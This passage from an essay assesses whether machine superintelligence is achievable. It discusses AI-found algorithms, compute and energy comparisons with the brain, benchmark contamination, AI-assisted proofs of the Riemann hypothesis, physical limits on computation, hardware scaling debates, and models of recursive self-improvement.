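| All-pairs shortest paths needs about n<sup>3</sup> steps | Refuted: n<sup>2.9995</sup> is enough |
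| 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>εn</sup> steps for some fixed ε | Refuted |
| 3-SAT needs more than 2<sup>n<sup>0.99</sup></sup> steps, and likewise for any power below 1 | Open |
| P and NP are different | Open, but widely believed |

The fourth assumption is equivalent to one that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Brunner and colleagues show that it can replace the Exponential Time Hypothesis in many hardness results, with only a tiny reduction in the exponent.

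None of these algorithms would help run a silicon brain. For a billion numbers, lowering the 3SUM exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, and a 2% increase in the work per step would cancel that out. The list would need about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers for the lower exponent to halve the number of steps.

The 3-SAT algorithms are even less practical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses (the individual conditions). Majdoddin (2026) finds in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that, on formulas with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's algorithm beats the best existing methods only above about 2<sup>33858</sup> clauses. His improvements reduce this threshold to 2<sup>420</sup>, or about 10<sup>126</sup>,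 still far more clauses than there are atoms in the observable universe. He also proves that no algorithm of the same general design can help with 3-SAT as a whole below about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables.

The refutations also leave the arguments of Walsh and of van Rooij and colleagues largely unaffected. 3SUM and shortest paths were tractable before and still are, while 3-SAT has no known polynomial algorithm. The theorem about Dr. Ingenia assumes that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, and that assumption has not been refuted. But decades of failed attempts had seemed to be good evidence for the assumptions that were refuted, so critics who argue that nobody will ever find a thinking program because nobody has yet should be less confident.

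How these algorithms were found matters more to the singularitarian argument than the algorithms themselves. In 2011, Aaronson thought that designing faster algorithms was one of the tasks at which people might keep their advantage. Anthropic reports that its model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). Searching for an algorithm means searching for a program, and the model's search succeeded where people had failed since 1999. However, its target was unusually clear because a computer can check a proof, and no comparable test exists for whether a program thinks better than its predecessor.

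## Machine intelligence that does not copy the brain

A machine can do a person's job without doing what the person's brain does. Someone with a pencil might take two minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers. On Carlsmith's median estimate, a simulation of that person's brain would perform

120 seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second = 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations

to get the answer, and a processor gets it with one multiplication. Most of the simulated work would go on things the sum doesn't need, such as keeping the person upright.

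Objections based on biological detail therefore don't automatically apply to machines that engineers design or train from scratch. Spiking dendrites, the cell chemistry Chirimuuta describes and Landgrebe and Smith's 10<sup>26</sup> particles all make a brain harder to copy, but a machine that doesn't model neurons doesn't have to reproduce them. To apply these objections to such machines, a critic would have to show that every workable method of thinking depends on the same details.

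Other objections still apply to machines that do not copy the brain. A robot's controller still has to respond in time, a data centre still has to pay for electricity, and problems that are hard for every algorithm stay hard. Finding the program becomes harder, because engineers have no finished brain to copy. Their search relies mainly on computation and training examples.

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models. Each is an artificial neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it text, have it predict each next token, and adjust the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of predictions, they give it problems to solve and adjust the numbers again to make successful answers more likely.

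Some defenders of this method appeal to the universal approximation theorem. It implies that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, as closely as one likes, if it has enough units. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will ever find the right numbers, and that it assumes a fixed function to find. Training minimizes the average error on n examples,

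(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>),

where f is the network, x<sub>i</sub> an input, y<sub>i</sub> the correct output and ℓ a measure of how wrong the network's output is. A low average error guarantees little about inputs of a different kind, and they argue that human life keeps producing those. They are right that the theorem offers no guarantee. But people have no guarantee of coping with new situations either, and researchers can test how well a trained network does.

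### Training compared with a human lifetime

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The run was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Figures for other leading models are often guesses. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as speculative.

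A person's first 30 years last about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds. Multiplying that by an estimate of the brain's speed gives the total computation the brain does in that time.

| Estimate of the brain's operations per second | Total over 30 years | Grok 4's training, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> (lowest synapse count) | 10<sup>22</sup> | 50,000 times as much |
| 10<sup>15</sup> (Carlsmith's median) | 10<sup>24</sup> | 500 times as much |
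| 10<sup>17</sup> (highest synapse count) | 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 times as much |
| 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> (Beniaguev's network for every neuron) | 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> | One 4,000th as much |
| 10<sup>25</sup> (Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry) | 10<sup>34</sup> | One 20-millionth as much |

On the low and middle estimates of the brain's computation, training a language model is an inefficient way to produce intelligence. On the high estimates it is very efficient, which is a problem for critics who use those estimates to argue that silicon lacks the resources to think. If a brain does 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, then xAI produced a system that can program and answer scientific questions with a tiny fraction of the computation a person's brain does while growing up. Higher estimates therefore suggest that such tasks require a smaller share of the brain's computation.

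The energy comparison doesn't depend on how we count the brain's operations. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years, and training Grok 4 took nearly 60,000 times as much. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for training would cost $31 million, about 6% of the total cost of training.

The totals for the brain and Grok 4 leave out the search for a good starting point, which was evolution for the brain and earlier experiments for Grok 4. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article by Transformer, reports that AI companies use a lot of computation to find out which training recipes work before committing to a large run. It adds that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, so the size of a run is only a rough guide to how good the resulting model is.

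Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computation used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. If costs kept rising at that rate from Grok 4's $490 million, a training run would cost $6 billion after two years and about $74 billion after four. A few companies can afford $6 billion, but $74 billion would strain even them.

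### Learning from less data

Brains still need far fewer examples. In 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion English words. A person who heard 150 words a minute, 16 hours a day, for 30 years would hear

150 × 60 × 16 × 365 × 30 ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> words.

The model's training text was about 7,000 times as long, and nobody really listens to speech all day.

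People also learn from what they see and touch. By Moravec's figures, each eye sends the brain about ten million signals about edges or motion a second. Over 30 years of waking life, both eyes would send more than 10<sup>16</sup>, hundreds of times the number of tokens in Llama's training text. But most of those signals repeat what the eye sent a moment earlier, and people born blind still learn to talk and reason well. Evolution has also given the brain a useful starting structure, though the small size of the genome limits how much specific knowledge that structure can include.

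This inefficiency matters most when examples are scarce, as with a rare disease or the unwritten habits of one office. Landgrebe and Smith go further, arguing that machines can never acquire practical intelligence, the skill that guides much of our behaviour without conscious thought, because nobody could ever supply the relevant training data. That claim is too strong as it stands, since robots have already learned some practical skills. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) suggests that models could get around a shortage of human data by generating their own through practice in simulations and in the real world. This works best when success can be checked automatically.

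### The falling price of an answer

Training is a one-off expense, and running the finished model is much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that it fell by about 47% a quarter. After a year, the price is

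0.53<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.08

of what it was, a 13-fold drop.

Roodman and Bye's main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, which they calculate as a 725-fold drop. Their average rate of 13-fold a year would give only a 47-fold drop over 18 months. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

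The price also gives a rough ceiling on the energy used. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, $0.0004 buys 14,400 joules, enough to run a human brain for 12 minutes. Unless OpenAI charges less for answers than the electricity costs, GPT-5.6 Luna uses no more energy on a question than a human brain does in 12 minutes. For o3, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about six days. On this kind of task, a machine that doesn't copy the brain may already be close to the brain's energy efficiency, although its training used vastly more energy.

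A price can fall for reasons unrelated to efficiency, such as competition or a company's willingness to lose money. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms together cut the underlying computing cost of a fixed workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Estimates also vary with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

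These falling prices are for abilities that machines already have, while the cost of training the best new model keeps rising. Singularitarians can reasonably expect today's machine abilities to become very cheap, but they can't infer from this trend what it will cost to reach an ability that no machine has yet.

### Contaminated and flawed benchmarks

All these prices depend on test scores, and Landgrebe and Smith deny that the scores measure thinking. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems taken from public software projects. The best models scored nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset checked by humans. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on that subset. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them.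 They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which strongly suggests that the solutions were in the training data, a problem called contamination.

These two faults push scores in opposite directions. Some of the flawed tests rejected working solutions, which makes a model look worse than it is. The 59.4% figure comes from problems chosen because a model struggled with them, so it isn't the error rate for the whole benchmark. An audit also found errors in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Correcting them raised the models' scores and left their ranking broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcement.

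Contamination is the more serious charge, because it can make memory look like reasoning. Landgrebe and Smith point to SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. When it came out, leading models scored about 23% on it, while similar models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the newer test is also harder, so only part of the gap comes from contamination. They also cite a study in which some commercial models could guess the hidden wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination.

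GPQA, one of the tests they name as at risk, is the source of the 725-fold price drop. If its questions have leaked into training data since January 2025, a small, cheap model could reach 75% partly from memorized answers. Prices for game-based puzzles fell more slowly, by 7- to 10-fold a year. These puzzles are harder to memorize because a program can easily generate new positions, so the slower rate, though still very fast, may be a better guide to the falling cost of reasoning.

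Landgrebe and Smith accept that a flawed test can't show that an ability is absent, and write that the audits "do not by themselves supply an empirical case against its possibility". The way to settle the question is to look at problems that were still unsolved when the models were trained.

### Proofs that nobody could have memorized

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Generations of mathematicians failed to prove the hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean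 code.

The proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked every step. Two of those programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

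Contamination can't explain this result, because there was no proof to memorize. Claude had learned existing techniques from its training data, but human mathematicians also start from published work. Landgrebe and Smith were wrong, at least about mathematics, when they predicted a month before the proof appeared that fresh, uncontaminated tests would show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material".

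It is less clear how much of the thinking was Claude's. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the analogous setting for the real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied tens of ideas that left him in awe. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a machine can do together, with the machine doing much of the creative work.

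Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much computing power the proof took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed it. An earlier, smaller result gives some idea of the effort. An unreleased Claude model raised the proven share of zeros on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, it tried 650 ideas that failed and produced 31 million tokens. A person talking at 150 words a minute would need about 2,600 hours to say that much. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect those techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

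OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 involved much less human guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that the company released 377 results, most from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. Genewein and colleagues report that many of the manuscripts were formalized in Lean, so a computer can check them. People have to check the rest by reading, so the evidence for those is weaker.

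Of two other machine-checked results, one could owe more to memory than the Riemann proof does, and the other less. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so Claude could have recalled the main ideas, though not the 13 million lines of code. By contrast, Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote its results fully in Lean.

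Landgrebe and Smith could still reply that mathematics obeys explicit rules, since they distinguish such systems from complex ones such as people and societies. A computer could check the result, as with the 3-SAT algorithm, but there is no comparable check for raising a child or negotiating a treaty. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns of the dangers of AI, as expecting the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would include much of engineering and programming, but many of the things people think about can't be tested that way.

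### Uneven abilities

The same generation of models does badly at some ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which the group gave six models real tasks from its own office. The models included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The machine is also weak at explaining ideas to people. Alpöge released no readable version of the Riemann proof. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version ran to 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real length was 60,000. A human mathematician who proved the hypothesis would normally be able to tell colleagues why it is true. Finding a short explanation may be a separate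 task on which the machine will soon improve, but neither Claude nor Alpöge has found one yet.

Physical tasks lag as well. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median estimate for when all work will be automated is 2040, while his opponent in the discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, expects superintelligence in 2027.

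This unevenness makes "human level" a poor description of any current system. A person who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis could easily learn routine office work, because human abilities tend to occur together. A machine's spectacular result in one field is weak evidence about how it will do in another, because machine abilities don't tend to occur together. For the same reason, a list of failures doesn't show that machines can't think, just as slowness at long division doesn't show that people can't.

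### Thinking in general and one person's mind

The proofs settle one part of the dispute over premise 3. They show that silicon can do some of the hardest intellectual work people have attempted, without simulating neurons, and that at least one company can afford it. Anyone who still argues that thinking requires the brain's chemistry must mean another kind of thinking or include consciousness in the definition. It remains an open question whether one machine can match people at everything they do. The office tests are evidence that current models can't, but not that machines in general can't.

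None of this makes it easier to reproduce a particular person. A language model learns patterns from millions of writers, which can produce a capable mind without copying any individual's. One could train a model on everything a person has written, but that would be very little data. A million words of diaries and letters come to about 6 million bytes. At one byte per synapse, the person's brain holds 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, nearly 17 million times as much. Much of what makes people who they are is never written down, including how they move and what they would do in situations they never faced.

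A good imitation might still satisfy the person's friends, as Aaronson suggested of his mockup, but someone who hopes to survive as a computer program still needs whole brain emulation, despite its scanning problem and uncertain cost. The success of language models has, if anything, weakened the commercial reason to solve those problems, since a company that wants a machine to do mathematics no longer needs to copy a mathematician's brain.

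## Advantages of silicon and the physical limits on them

Once a human-level program runs on a chip, its owner can move it to a faster computer, give it more memory or start a second copy. According to Premise 4, such changes would enable it to surpass the brain. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large group of minds that together far outperform any existing organization. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer. Hutter observes that people are similarly more intelligent than dogs, not just faster.

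Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. Each also has limits.

| Advantage | What it allows | A possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Reading several books in seconds | Sensors and motors have to keep up |
| Faster internal processing | Longer reasoning, or many lines of thought at once | Diminishing returns |
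| Larger working memory | Memorizing large parts of the internet | The time it takes to fetch data |
| Moving between computers | Upgrading to a faster machine, perhaps without stopping | The new machine must be powerful enough |
| Exact copying | Backups, pauses and extra workers on demand | Copies share the original's mistakes |
| Sharing experience | Pooling what many copies learn | Watching a recording can teach less than acting |

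A trained AI model can be copied exactly, which has no equivalent in human life. A surgeon trains for more than a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. A company that trains one capable model can run as many copies as it has computers for. xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, so if it ran a million copies, the training would cost $490 per copy.

Copies could also organize themselves in ways people can't. A chief executive who spent half an hour with each of 10,000 employees would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. A machine with 10,000 copies could hold all the conversations at once, though it would still have to combine what the copies heard. But Hutter sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the result. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, and Genewein and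 colleagues consider it an open question whether near-identical copies can gain as much from working together.

Running a program faster or making more copies of it doesn't guarantee good decisions. More computing power can improve decisions if the program uses it well, for instance by considering more moves in a game. But Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem, even chess. The big improvements came from methods that search fewer possibilities.

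### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh thinks singularitarians expect too much from speed. He adapts an example from Vinge to argue that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he doubts that a higher clock speed could replace them.

Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years to practise might learn to play decent chess. People have already taught animals some sign language and simple arithmetic. He also notes that some people have near-normal abilities despite missing most of their brain, which suggests that brain structures are quite general. He compares the dog to Intel's 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognize live speech but could have done so at a higher speed.

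Yampolskiy's comparison with processors relies on what he needs to show. A faster 286 could recognize speech because programmers know how to write speech recognition software, but nobody knows whether a dog's brain could learn chess at any speed. The medical cases involve human brains that kept human abilities, so they don't show that a dog's brain could acquire them.

Still, Walsh's dog is a poor model for premise 4, which starts with a machine that already thinks as well as a person. The example argues against expecting speed to turn a weak mind into a strong one, but it doesn't show that speeding up a strong mind would achieve little. A mathematician who could do a century's work in a month would be superhuman in any useful sense, even if every idea were one that a person could have had.

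### When experiments set the pace

Hutter points out that if a simulated world and everyone in it sped up by the same factor, the inhabitants wouldn't notice, because their surroundings would keep pace with their thoughts. If they had a window onto the real world, they would see it slow down. People outside could record events in the simulation and replay them slowly, so a speed superintelligence need not be incomprehensible.

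Speeding up only the thinker gives the machine more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it also receives less new information per hour of its own time. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a limited amount of information, however long they think about it.

Consider a researcher who thinks for a while, runs an experiment that takes a month, and uses the result to plan the next one. If thinking takes time T, the experiment takes time E, and a machine thinks k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

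(T + E) / (T/k + E).

With k = 1,000 and E = 30 days, the gain depends almost entirely on how much of the work was thinking.

| Thinking before each experiment | A person's time per round | The machine's time per round | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31 days | 30 days and 1.4 minutes | 1.03 times |
| 30 days | 60 days | 30 days and 43 minutes | 2 times |
| 1 year | 395 days | 30 days and 9 hours | 13 times |

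A mathematician who needs no experiments gets the full 1,000-fold speedup. In the other cases, making the machine a million times faster instead of 1,000 times would hardly change the result.

During each month-long experiment, however, the machine has 1,000 months, or 83 years, of thinking time, which it could use to reanalyse old data or design a test that replaces several others. It could also run experiments side by side. Twenty-four would take two years one after another but a month together, if none depends on another's result and the laboratory has room. Where an accurate simulation exists, the machine may not need the physical experiment. Speed therefore helps least in fields where each step depends on a slow result that nobody can simulate, such as how a drug affects people over ten years.

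### The ultimate physical limits

A machine's size limits how fast it can think, because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. A human brain is nearly 20 centimetres long and its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a message from front to back takes at least 2 milliseconds. Light covers 600 kilometres in that time, so a silicon brain running at human speed could be 600 kilometres across and have the same internal delays as ours. One that thought 1,000 times faster would have to fit within 600 metres, and one that thought a million times faster within 60 centimetres.

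Other limits apply to computing speed and memory. Bremermann's limit, named after the physicist Hans Bremermann, is the most information a given mass can process per second. It equals mc²/h, where m is the mass, c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second for one kilogram. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits in a sphere of radius R that contains energy E:

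bits ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2),

where ħ is h divided by 2π. A one-litre sphere with a mass of one kilogram can hold at most about 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. This is much lower than the 10<sup>68</sup> bits from Deutsch's formula, which depends only on surface area, because so little matter can't use all the states the space allows.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do if only the laws of physics limited it. An operation that takes time Δt requires an average energy of at least πħ/(2Δt), so a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. If all the energy in a kilogram of matter is available, the limit is 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second.

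| Limit | Value | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> metres per second | About 100 metres per second |
| Bremermann's limit, 1 kg | 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second | No agreed figure in bits |
| Bekenstein bound, 1 kg in 1 litre | 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits | About 10<sup>15</sup> bits, at one byte per synapse |
| Lloyd's computer, 1 kg in 1 litre | 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second | 10<sup>15</sup>, on Carlsmith's median |

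Nobody will build Lloyd's computer. According to Science News' *Going to digital extremes*, the fastest version would convert its entire mass to energy during its only run, equivalent to 21 million tons of TNT. Lloyd calculates that from outside it would look like an object at a billion degrees. But a computer 10<sup>20</sup> times slower would still be more than 10<sup>15</sup> times faster than the brain. Landauer's limit is much tighter, but it would still let a 20-watt machine erase about seven million bits for each brain operation, using Carlsmith's median estimate.

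These limits rule out a machine that can do anything, but a superhuman machine only has to do better than people. Hutter thinks the universe probably doesn't contain enough matter to build a perfect Go player, yet machines already beat every human player. But even a superintelligence couldn't outdo people at some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, which anyone can learn to play perfectly.

Walsh argues that intelligence may have other limits, which could be close to our own level. He compares them to Dunbar's number, the roughly 100 to 250 stable relationships that a person can maintain. But that figure comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates, which suggests that a larger brain would have a higher limit. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be too far away to matter in practice, which is plausible for the physical limits. He also suggests that the constants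 of physics might change faster than machines improve, but this is pure speculation.

### What the limits leave undecided

Physics isn't the only source of limits. Genewein and colleagues list several kinds, all of which would apply to a superintelligence.

| Kind of limit | What it means for a superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | It can't exceed the bounds on signals, energy, computing speed and memory |
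| Real time | It must wait for events it can't simulate precisely enough, such as those in living bodies or economies |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are impossible |
| Ignorance | Imprecise and incomplete measurements limit what it can predict and control |
| Complexity theory | Some problems remain too hard to solve exactly |
| Logic | Some questions have no answer that any program can find |

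They admit that these limits don't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing, restore the pre-industrial climate or simulate a full human brain. The real-time limit means that a ten-year trial of an ageing treatment takes ten years, unless a simulation can replace it, but we can't infer from it how many trials a cure would need or whether a cure exists. Critics who say that a superintelligence could never cure ageing would need an argument from biology, as would singularitarians who say that it surely could.

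### Limits on chips and data centres

The way people make and use chips sets much lower limits. Walsh notes that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1975. The thinnest parts of a modern transistor are about 5 nanometres, or 20 silicon atoms, across, so manufacturers can't keep shrinking them in the same way for long. They can join several chips together or stack layers of circuits, but stacking makes it harder to remove heat.

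The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers, whose estimate of the brain's computing power is among the highest, argued in a forum comment that silicon packed as densely as the brain would overheat. He added that manufacturers can hardly stack a few extra layers of memory without ruining too many chips. A silicon brain running at human speed can avoid the problems of dense packing by spreading out, because its signals have time to travel hundreds of kilometres.

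A faster mind has to be more compact, because its signals have less time to cross it. On Carlsmith's median and the efficiency of Nvidia's Rubin data centre, a mind 1,000 times faster than ours needs 50 to 600 kilowatts, which is easy to cool in a building 600 metres long. A mind a million times faster needs 50 to 600 megawatts in a ball 60 centimetres across. Even 50 megawatts in that space is more than 400 kilowatts per litre, about four times the power density of a typical nuclear reactor core. With anything like current chips, heat would therefore rule out a million-fold speed-up, but not a thousand-fold one, for a mind that sends signals across itself as often as a brain does.

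Enlarging a machine takes time as well as money. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, names logic chips, memory and power as the three bottlenecks. A program can copy itself onto idle computers in minutes, but people have to build each additional chip factory and power station.

### Dettmers against superintelligence

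Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that people who expect superintelligence treat computation as abstract and forget that it is physical. His main example is moving data. A processor keeps recently used data in small memories called caches. The smallest cache is the fastest because it is closest to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Larger caches use the same technology but are slower because signals have farther to go. By his account, the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed for arithmetic but help less with movement. He thinks a manufacturer could easily put 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s on one chip, but the memory couldn't supply data fast enough for the chip to use that capacity.

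Dettmers also claims that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. Suppose each equal improvement in a model takes ten times as much computation as the last. While chips were getting exponentially cheaper, a company could keep improving its models without exponentially larger budgets. Once chips stop getting cheaper, each improvement costs ten times as much as the one before.

He thinks they have stopped. He writes that the performance per dollar of GPUs, the chips that run most AI, peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers could add only once, such as faster memory and numbers stored in fewer bits. Now that numbers are down to four bits, he thinks little is left except better ways of connecting chips, and he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. In December 2025, he said scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. He concludes that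 superintelligence is a fantasy, because even a very capable machine would face the same costs and could only fill gaps in what people can already do.

He also defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a machine that can do everything people do, including physical work, and argues that the data needed to train robots is too expensive to collect. This definition is stricter than premise 4 requires, since a machine could surpass us at thinking without being able to do physical work.

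### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads research on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied a week later with an essay arguing that AGI can happen. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his case. Leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity, and finished models often use less than 10% when answering questions. Better software, designed together with the hardware, could recover much of the rest. Fu adds that the models of the time had been trained on older chips, so they didn't yet reflect what the newest clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs could do.

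Fu is right that utilization can improve, but developers can make this gain only once. Going from 20% to 100% would make training five times faster. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues, so even full utilization would equal only about 14 months of growth. Low utilization may also support Dettmers's point about memory, because processors often sit idle while they wait for data.

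Fu and Dettmers disagree less about what AI can already do. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents had become good enough to help write GPU software, which he considers some of the hardest programming. Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind.

### Hardware and spending since then

The evidence supports Dettmers on moving data. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, could read about 0.9 terabytes per second from its main memory, while the B200 reads about 8. Memory speed therefore rose ninefold, while peak arithmetic speed rose roughly 36-fold, partly because the B200 calculates with shorter numbers. To keep its arithmetic circuits fully occupied, a B200 has to perform about 560 eight-bit operations for every byte it reads.

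His claim that chips stopped improving is harder to defend. Memory speed rose ninefold from the V100 to the B200, although a B200 also costs several times as much. Genewein and colleagues report that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, but an average over that period can't show what has happened since 2018. Energy efficiency has clearly kept improving. Epoch AI finds that it rises 40% a year for AI chips, which means it doubles about every 25 months. That is slower than the long-term trend Walsh cites, in which computations per joule doubled every 19 months.

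AI's abilities have not levelled off either, though Dettmers suspected they might. Within a year of his essay, AI systems had refuted long-standing assumptions in computer science and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. His forecast about scaling runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge.

Hardware is also only one source of growth. Genewein and colleagues combine three annual rates to estimate the growth of "effective compute", which counts more efficient programs as if they were extra hardware:

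1.5 (computing per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (more efficient algorithms) ≈ 11.

They round this down to 10 and warn that the true figure is very uncertain. If computing per dollar stopped improving, the total would still grow 7.5-fold a year, or threefold if spending also stopped growing. Dettmers would doubt even the threefold growth, because he thinks the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is close to the physical optimum. But most past efficiency gains came from many small changes, so he would have to show that those are running out too.

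Spending can't keep growing at that rate for long. A 2.5-fold annual increase multiplies it nearly 100-fold in five years. If the world spent $500 billion on AI hardware in the first year, it would spend about $49 trillion a year five years later, roughly two-fifths of current world economic output. Long before then, investors would need AI to earn enormous sums, or growth would have to come mostly from better chips and algorithms.

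## Self-improvement and the time each cycle takes

The last premise is that a machine that outperforms the brain will improve its own design, and that its successors will do the same. Good expected an intelligence explosion to follow. Whether it does depends on how much each cycle improves the system and on the generation time, the time between one system and its improved successor.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

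The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, showed how self-improvement could in theory produce infinite growth in a finite time. In a simplified version of his model, computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. AI researchers, running on the computers they are improving, then take over. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

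2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After four years, the speed is infinite.

Solomonoff's own equations also include money. Let c be the size of the computer-science community, counting machines, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys and R the annual spending on AI. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac,

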